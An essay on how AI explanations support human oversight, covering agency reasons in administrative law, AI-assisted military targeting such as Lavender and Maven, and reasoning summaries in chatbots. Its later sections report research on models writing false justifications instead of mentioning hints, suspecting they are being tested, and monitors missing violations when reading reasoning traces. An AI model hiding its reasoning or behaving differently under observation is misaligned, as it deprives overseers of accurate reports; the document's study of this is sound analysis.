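Courts can punish agencies for giving false reasons, mainly by setting their decisions aside. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, appeared to be contrived. This threat discourages officials from lying, but it does not deter a language model, which has no career to lose and may confabulate, or state something specific and false without intending to deceive anyone. A court can still penalise the agency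 that uses the model, which gives the agency a reason to test it first.

Finally, a court can send the decision back. When a court did this to the SEC, the commissioners had to work out a new justification and put their names to it. A language model can write a new justification in seconds, and another if the court rejects that one, so ordering a new explanation achieves little. However, the agency can rerun the model on the same claim with the worker's age changed and see whether it still refuses the claim, a test no court could have run on the Secretary of Agriculture.

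### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They claim that opaque AI systems are, or easily could be, at least as transparent as human decision-makers. If so, they argue, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from these systems, since society already accepts decisions from people.

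The best-known evidence for the first premise is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In other experiments, people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people often explain themselves by using common ideas about cause and effect, without observing their own thinking. In the terms of the first section, such reasons are plausible and sincere but can be unfaithful.

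These experiments do not show how often officials misreport their reasons. The shoppers were choosing between identical stockings, so they had no good reason for their choice, whereas an official who has spent weeks on a case probably knows some of what persuaded them. Misreporting is a greater risk in decisions that depend on impressions. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that lenders are swayed by how much they like an applicant in the first few seconds.

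Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but think it should consist of the few important reasons that people normally give each other, not an account of the system's inner workings. They criticise a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which said in 2018 that no AI system should make decisions with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could explain them fully. Such a rule could keep accurate systems out of fields such as medicine, although doctors can't meet that standard either.

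In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill disputes the second premise. He argues that people's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly how they go wrong, whereas AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. A judge knows to look for prejudice or favouritism in an official, but might never suspect that a model refuses claims because of how a clinic formats its reports. Hill concedes that if AI merely copied human racism, Zerilli and colleagues would have a powerful reply, but he worries that it will produce new forms of discrimination that are harder to detect. He is too generous in calling human processes "safe", given how much discrimination they have produced, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that they are familiar.

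Another difference is that a fault in a model can affect far more people than a fault in one official. Imagine 500 claims examiners who each decide 200 claims a year. If one of them has a hidden prejudice that leads to wrong refusals in 2 per cent of cases, four people are wrongly refused each year. If the agency replaces all 500 with one model that has the same fault, 2,000 people are. The agency also can no longer find the fault by noticing that one examiner refuses more claims than the others. But a single correction could fix the fault everywhere. Because one model decides every claim, testing it thoroughly is more necessary and takes less work per decision.

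Critics also point out that, unlike an official, a model cannot be fired or sued. This is a weaker argument for transparency, because lawmakers could make the agency or the supplier liable instead. Someone must still answer for the model, though, and whoever does will want to know how it fails.

In the 1941 ruling, Frankfurter protected the Secretary from questioning because it would undermine the independence of people who have to judge cases, not because his mind was impossible to examine. A model has no such independence to protect, so courts can reasonably allow tests on it that they would never allow on an official. Zerilli and colleagues are right that the law has never required officials to reveal their inner workings. But an official's reasons are acceptable partly because officials have a familiar psychology and face the threat of punishment, and neither is true of a model.

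### Caputo's proposal for reviewing substance

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI decisions could eventually be easier to review than human ones. As American government had to deal with the railways, the Depression and complex science, courts could not judge the substance of its decisions, so they demanded more procedure. A recent revision of the limit on fine-particle air pollution took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number. This paperwork records what officials say they thought, and skilled officials learn to write documents that survive review whatever their actual reasons were.

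Part of the proposal could work with current technology. Agencies would keep a dossier on each important AI system, covering its purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and changes. They would have to give notice if an update significantly altered outcomes or the factors behind them, for instance by shifting the emphasis in disability claims from work history to medical evidence. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had audited the system to a set standard, though challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw. Caputo prefers this to having agencies justify each AI output with ordinary reasons, which would show only "that the agency can tell a good story". If a system writes reasons, agencies should check its citations against the record and test whether the stated factors drive its decisions in similar cases.

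The more speculative part depends on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. An auditor might be able to see whether a model really considered an alternative proposed by a member of the public, or whether it showed activation patterns associated with deception. In 1936 the Supreme Court said that officials setting rates must not consider facts that should have no legal influence on the result. Judges can check whether such facts appear in an official's stated reasons, but not whether they influenced the official's thinking. Caputo suggests that if judges could check this in a model, and developers could also verify that the model pursued the goals set by law, the government could drop some of the procedure that now substitutes for such checks.

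This assumes that auditors can reliably read a model's reasons from its activations. Caputo acknowledges that current techniques give only limited insight into large models. A later section describes attempts to translate activations into words. Even a correct reading may not answer the legal question, because a model can represent a claimant's age without using it in the decision. An auditor who finds no sign of age may also have looked in the wrong place.

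The review would also be indirect, because judges would verify that experts had analysed the model and that other experts had reviewed the analysis, rather than examine the model themselves. Much like the Secretary of Agriculture, they would rely on findings that other people had prepared. By the standard of the 1938 ruling, claimants would need to be able to see and answer those findings, so in practice their own experts would need access to the model. Caputo's plan allows for this, since courts could order a supplier to disclose its secrets in confidence to a claimant's experts.

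Caputo also assumes that checking AI decisions will take far fewer resources than making them, and that the resources needed for audits will grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If they don't, he writes, the dossier will just be another layer of paperwork and the proposal will have failed. He would keep public participation in any case. Removing other safeguards, such as the right to answer proposed findings, would be unwise before interpretability has been shown to work on cases where the true reason is known, because people now rely on those safeguards to expose false reasons.

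Agencies can do some substantive review without interpretability. A benefits agency could rerun past refusals with only the claimants' ages changed to learn which claims to reopen first, just as a lender can rescore its refusals without the penalty for certain districts.

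## Approving military targets from a machine's recommendations

An officer may have seconds to decide whether to approve an air strike that nobody can undo, whereas judges can take years over an agency's reasons and send a bad decision back. Armies increasingly use AI decision support, software that sifts intelligence and suggests whom or what to attack but leaves the decision to people. The best-known example is Lavender, which Israel's military has used in Gaza. Most of the public evidence about how officers used it comes from anonymous sources, and the military disputes the most important parts.

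### What officers reportedly saw and checked

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war after Hamas's October 2023 attack. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for them in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar system without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

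Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive unlabelled learning. The developers have examples of suspected militants but no confirmed examples of civilians, so everyone else is unlabelled. A high rating then means that a person resembles the suspected militants, but that person could be either an undiscovered militant or a civilian with similar contacts.

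A bare rating gives an overseer even less information than a written rationale, and officers reportedly did not have to seek more. According to +972's sources, officers had to treat the system's marking of a person more or less as an order, and did not have to find out why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. For alleged junior militants, the only required identity check was that the person was male. The armed groups have no women members, so a marked woman was probably a mistake. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day, and that hearing a voice was enough to confirm that the person was male.

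The 20 seconds covered only this check. An assessment of how many civilians the strike might kill came afterwards, but two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

B. also described the error the check missed most often. A militant would give his phone to his son, his brother or another man, and the army would bomb that man at home. If the militant had given it to his wife, the officer would have heard a woman's voice and stopped.

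### The military's account

Israel's military (IDF, 2024) calls the claim that AI selects targets autonomously "completely false". Its statement, last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack. The military's regulations require a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. A commander then weighs the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians in that case and decides whether to strike. An entry in Lavender can never be the sole basis for an attack.

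Both accounts could be partly true, since the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what people did. But they contradict each other on whether anyone had to examine the evidence independently. A 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre supports part of the officers' account. He described a system that rated people by their likeness to known militants, and said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people made the final decisions. The 20-second figure has no such support and rests on B.'s word. The officers also differ about dates. Some said that the army approved wholesale reliance on Lavender about two weeks into the war, while another said that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after the first week or two. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully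 verify the reports without access to the systems.

### What 90 per cent accuracy told an officer

The sources said the army approved this use of Lavender after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. A spot check like this is a reasonable way to test a system. With a sample of 300, the true figure would probably lie between 87 and 93 per cent.

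However, affiliation with Hamas is a loose standard, because Hamas also governed Gaza. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the training data included civil defence workers. The result also applied only to the threshold the staff used when they drew the sample. B. said the army attacked people with lower ratings on days without enough targets. He also said that when the army defined militants more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose 10,000 people are above the original threshold and 9,000 of them are militants. If a lower threshold adds another 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 are militants, accuracy falls to 75 per cent and the number of people wrongly marked rises from 1,000 to 5,000.

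Even an up-to-date accuracy figure would not have shown an officer whether the person he was reviewing was one of the mistakes. The average can justify a policy of accepting the system's errors, and one source openly defended that policy, saying that checking junior militants was not worth an officer's time and that the army had to live with the margin of error. According to the sources, the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, though the IDF denies that such a kill list existed. At 90 per cent accuracy, 3,700 of them would have been mistakes. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

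### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two US missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials involved in it described their findings to the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018.

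According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an analyst noticed changes at the building and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years and never corrected the entry.

Planners then fed the site into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data and, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, runs Anthropic's language model Claude. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said that some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was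 at fault. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available report shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack.

If Maven had explained its recommendation by citing the site's listing as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the explanation could have been faithful even though the building was a school. The date when someone last verified the listing would have been more useful to an overseer. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some.

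*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, during which Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who were killed, were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish that the vehicle was a threat. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in 2017. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so nobody outside it can isolate the system's effect.

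### When people trust the machine over the gauges

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that also monitored the gauges and recommended actions. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the recommendation contradicted their training and the gauges, which were always correct.

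The study is convincing because it had a comparison group and because participants could see the right answer, so a lack of information can't explain their errors. But they were students with little at stake, and the percentages may differ for trained officers.

The error at Minab resembles the cases in which the aid failed to report an event. Maven gave no warning, and some staff apparently took this to mean that the intelligence was current. Explaining recommendations does little to prevent this kind of error, because there is no warning to explain. Lavender fits the pattern less well. Its users had no reliable gauges to consult, and an officer who accepts a marking because his superiors told him to is following an order, whether or not he trusts the machine.

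### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their definition covers the whole system, including its users and procedures, and sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, behaving differently when those reasons differ. The second, tracing, requires its behaviour to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understood what it could do, could influence it, and could recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

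In targeting, one relevant reason is whether someone is a fighter. According to the officers, Lavender and its users did not track this reliably. A man who received a militant's old phone could get a high rating because of the phone, and the officer checked only his sex. Defenders could reply that traditional intelligence also makes mistakes, and tracking is a matter of degree. The lowered thresholds are harder to defend, because a man could become a target when the army ran out of other targets, although nothing about him had changed. Analysts could restore tracking if they examined each case independently, as the IDF says its rules require.

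Tracing fails for an officer in B.'s position, who could not know why the system had marked someone. It may succeed for the commanders who approved the use of Lavender after the sample check, because they knew the approximate error rate and could have changed the threshold or required more verification. On this definition, those commanders are mainly responsible for the predictable errors.

Minab is a more difficult case. The walls and the playground were reasons the system should have responded to, and it did not, so tracking failed. As for tracing, the analyst who noticed the changes had no influence over the strike, and the people with influence apparently did not know about the changes.

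### Information, time and authority

The AI governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that a person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times, 2026). These problems have different remedies, so it helps to separate them.

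| What overseers lacked | Lavender, as officers described it | Minab, as officials described it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | They saw a rating without the evidence for it | The listing was outdated, and the correction was in another tool |
| Time | They spent about 20 seconds on each person | Work on target lists shrank from hours to minutes |
| Authority | Superiors told them to treat a marking like an order | Specialists in civilian harm had no role in planning |

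A better explanation would have helped most by giving officers more information. An officer who had seen that a rating depended on one phone, and that nobody had confirmed the phone's user in three months, would have known what to check.

It could also have saved some time, as the marked routes did in the maze experiments. But the shortage of time was partly a choice. Eighty checks of 20 seconds take less than half an hour, so even a busy officer could probably have spent longer on each. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day would have needed 37 days to spend an hour on each of 37,000 people. The army could have done this or attacked fewer people, but according to B., superiors were shouting at officers to bring more targets.

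An explanation does not give an officer the authority to reject a target the machine has marked. The IDF's rules formally leave the judgment to analysts, and +972's sources do not describe what happened to anyone who rejected a marking, so it is hard to know how much authority officers had. If they had to treat markings as orders, a clear explanation would have shown them more of the mistakes they were approving without letting them refuse. Of the four requirements for oversight, it would have improved epistemic access but not causal power.

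### A reviewer to blame, or a filter for errors

Green's warning that agencies can blame the person who supervises a flawed algorithm applies to armies too. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) build on Green's critique and argue that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures the public without specifying what the human does. They propose asking whether there is any evidence that the person's presence has an effect. B. described himself as a stamp, so his role would fail or nearly fail that test.

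Even the officer's brief check removed some errors. Suppose that Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and that three of those ten are women. At 20 seconds per person, an officer takes 33 minutes to remove the three women, leaving seven mistakes among 97 people. That is better than no check, but he has now approved seven wrong targets that he had no means of catching, which is what worries Elish. Hurried review can save lives, but that doesn't justify holding the reviewer responsible for the errors that remain.

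B. also defended the machine by saying that he trusted statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief is a good reason to doubt a reviewer's judgment about whom to add to a target list, but a weaker reason to stop him from taking people off it.

War on the Rocks argues that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at the speed AI allows, and should redesign it rather than abandon it. It proposes that they decide in advance which judgments must stay human and use AI to improve the review. Before Minab, the Pentagon had instead cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts, but the team's work included mapping civilian surroundings, and the playground was visible in satellite images.

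A short check helps most when it is aimed at known errors. B. knew that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that militants had passed to other men. He was already listening to the phone user's voice, and could have compared it with a recording of the militant if the army had one.

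## Reasoning summaries in chatbots

The Israeli officers said that Lavender gave them a rating without reasons, whereas many chatbots show several paragraphs of reasoning with each answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a medicine is overseeing it on a small scale, because they have to judge whether the answer is right and can ignore it if it seems wrong. But users of the leading chatbots generally see only a summary of the model's reasoning trace. The trace can omit signs of an error in the computation, and the summary can omit signs that were in the trace.

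### How a trace becomes a summary

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the network runs once through all its layers, taking the question and everything written so far as input. A single run can do only a limited number of successive calculations. A reasoning model gets around this limit by writing intermediate results into its trace, where later runs can use them. To find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, for example, it can write that 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then that 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and then that 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21. OpenAI says a trace can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, depending on the question.

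The three largest American developers offer summaries instead of these traces. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, and the guide gives the purpose as "preventing misuse" without explaining further. OpenAI also withholds the raw traces of its hosted models, and it sends programmers a summary only if they ask for one. It discards a conversation's stored reasoning if the programmer switches to another family of models, and it says this is to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. Concern about distillation would also explain why OpenAI hides traces, since they make good training material, but this is an inference. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that summaries offer insight into the model's reasoning, which does not explain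 why the trace itself is withheld.

Users may not even get a summary. Anthropic's newer models omit it by default, and Google warns that its summaries may be empty. Both companies return an encrypted copy of the reasoning. This lets the model continue a conversation, but the user cannot read it.

In late 2026, the full traces of these models are therefore visible mainly to the companies that run them. Some outside evaluators have access on the companies' terms. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily required the UK's AI Security Institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models, and that the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An older Anthropic guide, *extended thinking*, says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full trace, but that customers who need the traces of Claude 4 models can contact the sales team.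 Anyone can still read the traces of open-weight models by downloading and running them. These models include DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains for the latter.

### What the trace leaves out

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning traces by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

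Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that omitting a hint does not make a trace unfaithful, because the hint may have influenced the steps that the model wrote down. Suppose a hint points to answer C, and the model looks for an argument for C, finds a sound one and writes it out. The argument led to the answer, even though the trace omits why the model looked for it. For some models, more than half of the traces that had failed for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures.

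This is a fair objection to calling such traces false, but it doesn't help an overseer much. If the gap in April's employment led the hiring model to look for weaknesses in her application, a trace that listed those weaknesses could be faithful by some measures and still leave out the gap's influence, which is the one fact her manager needs.

The 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* defends traces more broadly (CoT stands for chain of thought). It predates the hint experiment and criticises two studies from 2023. In one, researchers replaced a model's trace with a corrupted version and counted the model as unfaithful if its answer did not change to match. The essay compares this to a machine that takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and returns control just before you name the language of Paris. You would be right to say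 "French", even though it contradicts what the machine made you say. Such tests measure whether the answer depends on the trace alone. A trace can fail them and still accurately record how the model reached an easy answer, or pass them and still carry a hidden message.

The essay also argues that the content of a trace helps the model reach its answer. Models that write a row of dots instead of a trace normally gain nothing from the extra computation, so on hard questions the reasoning has to pass through the words. This is a good reason to read traces, but a weaker reason to feel reassured when a trace mentions no problem. The essay accepts that traces can omit things, as people's explanations do, and predicts that they will mislead if training pressures models to hide their reasoning.

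Anthropic's researchers found false reasoning in another experiment, where the models seem to have been under less pressure. The researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hint, although, according to Exame, the reward was for the answer and not for hiding how the model reached it.

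A monitor that sees a model's full reasoning trace can miss more violations than one that sees only the model's actions. In a simulation run by the AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions for violations. It missed 19 per cent of the records containing violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the trace. OpenAI's published account does not include the number of records or a reason for the worse result, and in other experiments traces helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. A trace can contain a plausible justification for a violation as well as evidence of it.

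### What the summary leaves out

There is much less evidence on the second gap, between trace and summary. Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the trace, but gives no figure for how often they drop or change something important. Outsiders cannot measure this without seeing the traces. With open-weight models, they could check a sample of summaries against the traces, but the user studies described below mostly measured how people respond to summaries instead.

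A summary can be accurate and still leave out a remark that would have changed the reader's mind. In a November 2026 study that Exame describes, OpenAI searched for remarks in which its models suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, these appeared in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes it analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent. Such a remark is not part of the argument for an answer, so a summary of only the key ideas could easily omit it.

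Traces omit some of the reasons for a model's decisions, and summaries omit some of what the traces contain, so the omissions compound. Suppose a model ranks 100 applicants and wrongly marks down 20 of them for gaps in their employment. If its traces mention the employment gap in a quarter of those cases, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned hints, five of them reveal the problem. If the summaries keep four of those five mentions, a manager who reads every summary finds four of the 20 errors. Of the other 96 applicants, 16, or 17 per cent, were also wrongly marked down. That share would be 16 per cent (15 of 95) with the full traces and 20 per cent with no explanation at all. A summary that does not mention an employment gap should therefore barely reassure the manager, and a perfect summary would be only slightly better. The one-quarter rate comes from hints in exam questions,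 though, and the rate for job applications could be quite different.

### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people use traces and summaries when they cannot easily check the answer. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and showed each one eight questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

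The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, a one-sided explanation arguing for the answer, and a two-sided explanation arguing for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation after R1 had answered. The study's main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination from the first section, calculated here from the study's acceptance rates.

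| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | False trust (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not fit this conclusion well. False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. The researchers attribute this to those participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups came from the same pool and presumably knew no more. The full trace was informative, since it led people to accept many more right answers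 and no more wrong ones. It helped people tell the two apart about as much as the two-sided explanation did. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but the effect was smaller.

These results are tentative, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The difference between 54.2 and 46.9 per cent is roughly one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The rise in accepted right answers with a full trace is about two standard errors, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the judgments came from only 25 people.

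Participants found the full trace helpful for understanding the answer in only 56.5 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for one-sided explanations, which had no connection to how R1 reached its answer. They accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they did not, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent). A muddled trace may therefore be a useful warning, which a summary in tidy prose could remove. Consistent with this, people who found a summary unhelpful judged less accurately (58.3 per cent) than people who found a trace unhelpful. That comparison rests on few judgments, and the researchers did not set out to test it.

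### More trust and the same score

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence about summaries. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 Americans solve ten logic problems of the kind used in law school admissions, with help from a chatbot. The researchers chose the problems so that the chatbot got five of the ten right. A participant who copied every answer would score 5, and anyone who scored higher must have corrected some of the chatbot's mistakes.

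People who saw only GPT-5's answers solved 6.18 problems on average, and people who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11. Both groups believed they had solved about eight. With almost 190 people in each group, the summaries are unlikely to have raised scores by more than about a quarter of a problem. But people who saw summaries trusted the chatbot more, with an average rating of 3.83 on a five-point scale compared with 3.61, and found it more interesting to use. In the summary group, 28.6 per cent said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's, and 27.5 per cent said they mostly relied on the chatbot for answers.

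A third group saw full traces and scored only 5.46. This doesn't establish that full traces do more harm than summaries, because the group differed in two other ways. It used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's traces are not available. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but they may have differed in their mistakes or in how clearly they wrote. People in this group also had to press a button to see the final answer. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both differences and regard the comparison between summaries and bare answers as the cleanest.

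*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) attributes the extra trust to phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which resemble a person thinking aloud. According to the paper, readers therefore credit the model with human judgment and, if they also think it knows more than they do, defer to it. The paper concludes that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons. Its explanation fits the finding that summaries raised trust but not scores. That finding doesn't justify the recommendation, though, because summaries didn't lower scores either, and the people in Palod and colleagues' study who received no reasons did worst.

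### Which errors people can find

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people could find a specific fault in the reasoning, which neither experiment above did. They planted errors, such as a miscalculation or a false premise, in explanations by GPT-5 and asked 50 people to point to the faulty step. Each person saw the same problem explained in six formats, some with an error and some without. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7 per cent of the correct explanations. With the most popular format, in which the model first laid out a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step only 57.1 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm on 19.2 per cent of the correct explanations.

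The percentages come from at most 50 judgments per format, split between faulty and correct explanations. People could also compare versions of the same problem, which chatbot users cannot do. More importantly, the explanations averaged about four steps, so the plain format was closer in length to a summary than to a real trace. The result suggests that people can find errors in a short explanation if it still contains the faulty step.

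A summary may well leave that step out, and people are bad at noticing what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's moral judgment of a situation, such as whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, along with the reasoning behind it. Each person judged one example. The researchers altered some of the reasoning by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

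| Reasoning | People who reported an error (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5 |
| A step missing | 39.4 |
| An invented detail | 66.3 |
| A contradiction | 69.0 |

People were about half as good at detecting a missing step (d′ = 0.75) as a contradiction (d′ = 1.51). Those who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read the unaltered reasoning. Missing steps were also the hardest errors for AI models to detect. Some of these steps may have seemed too obvious to state, so not every miss was necessarily a failure of oversight. Confident wording also reduced the share of people who reported an error, from 50.4 per cent with cautious wording to 40.5 per cent. These figures include unaltered reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than worse at spotting them.

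Park and colleagues did not test summaries, but summaries omit steps by design. When a step is missing, a reader cannot tell whether the trace lacked it, which would be a reason to doubt the answer, or the summary left it out for brevity.

Anthropic's sample summary, for the divisor problem above, keeps all three divisions, so anyone can confirm the answer in a minute. Readers of OpenAI's sample, which is for a question about the capital of France, learn that the question is simple and that a hint of the city's charm might be nice, but they get nothing to check. A summary can therefore help people catch errors if it keeps the steps they can verify, much as a marked route did in the maze experiments. Without those steps, it is more likely to increase their trust than their ability to judge the answer.

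### When the reader knows more than the model

Users sometimes don't need the explanation, because they have information the model lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether reading a model's reasoning makes people neglect such information. They had 752 people act as hiring managers, who made an initial decision about each applicant, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the AI had ratings of each applicant's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating of how well the applicant's personality fitted the job, which represented what a manager might learn in an interview. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating, which counted for more than either of the others.

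The extra rating raised participants' accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning from the AI, 16.2 points when they saw brief reasoning and 15.0 points when they saw a longer version. In these rounds, they agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time without reasoning, 81.3 per cent with the brief version and 81.7 per cent with the long one. So participants still used the extra rating, but gave it somewhat less weight after reading the AI's reasoning, which could not have taken it into account.

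The difference of two or three points is modest, and the hiring decisions followed an artificial formula. Still, participants had already decided for themselves and knew what the AI lacked, which rules out some simple explanations. The experiment also suggests that shortening the reasoning does not prevent the problem, since the brief version increased agreement almost as much as the full one, though it was only about the first third of the argument and not a real summary. If April's manager has met her and thinks highly of her, a fluent paragraph about her ranking could lead the manager to discount that interview, even though the paragraph contains no evidence about the interview.

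### Arguments for and against the answer

One-sided reasoning presents only the case for an answer, so readers have to think of objections themselves. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study supplied some objections, and people who read them accepted the smallest share of wrong answers. This is probably because an objection directs attention to a particular step. Someone who could not find a mistake in a chemistry problem on their own may still be able to judge whether a suggested mistake is real.

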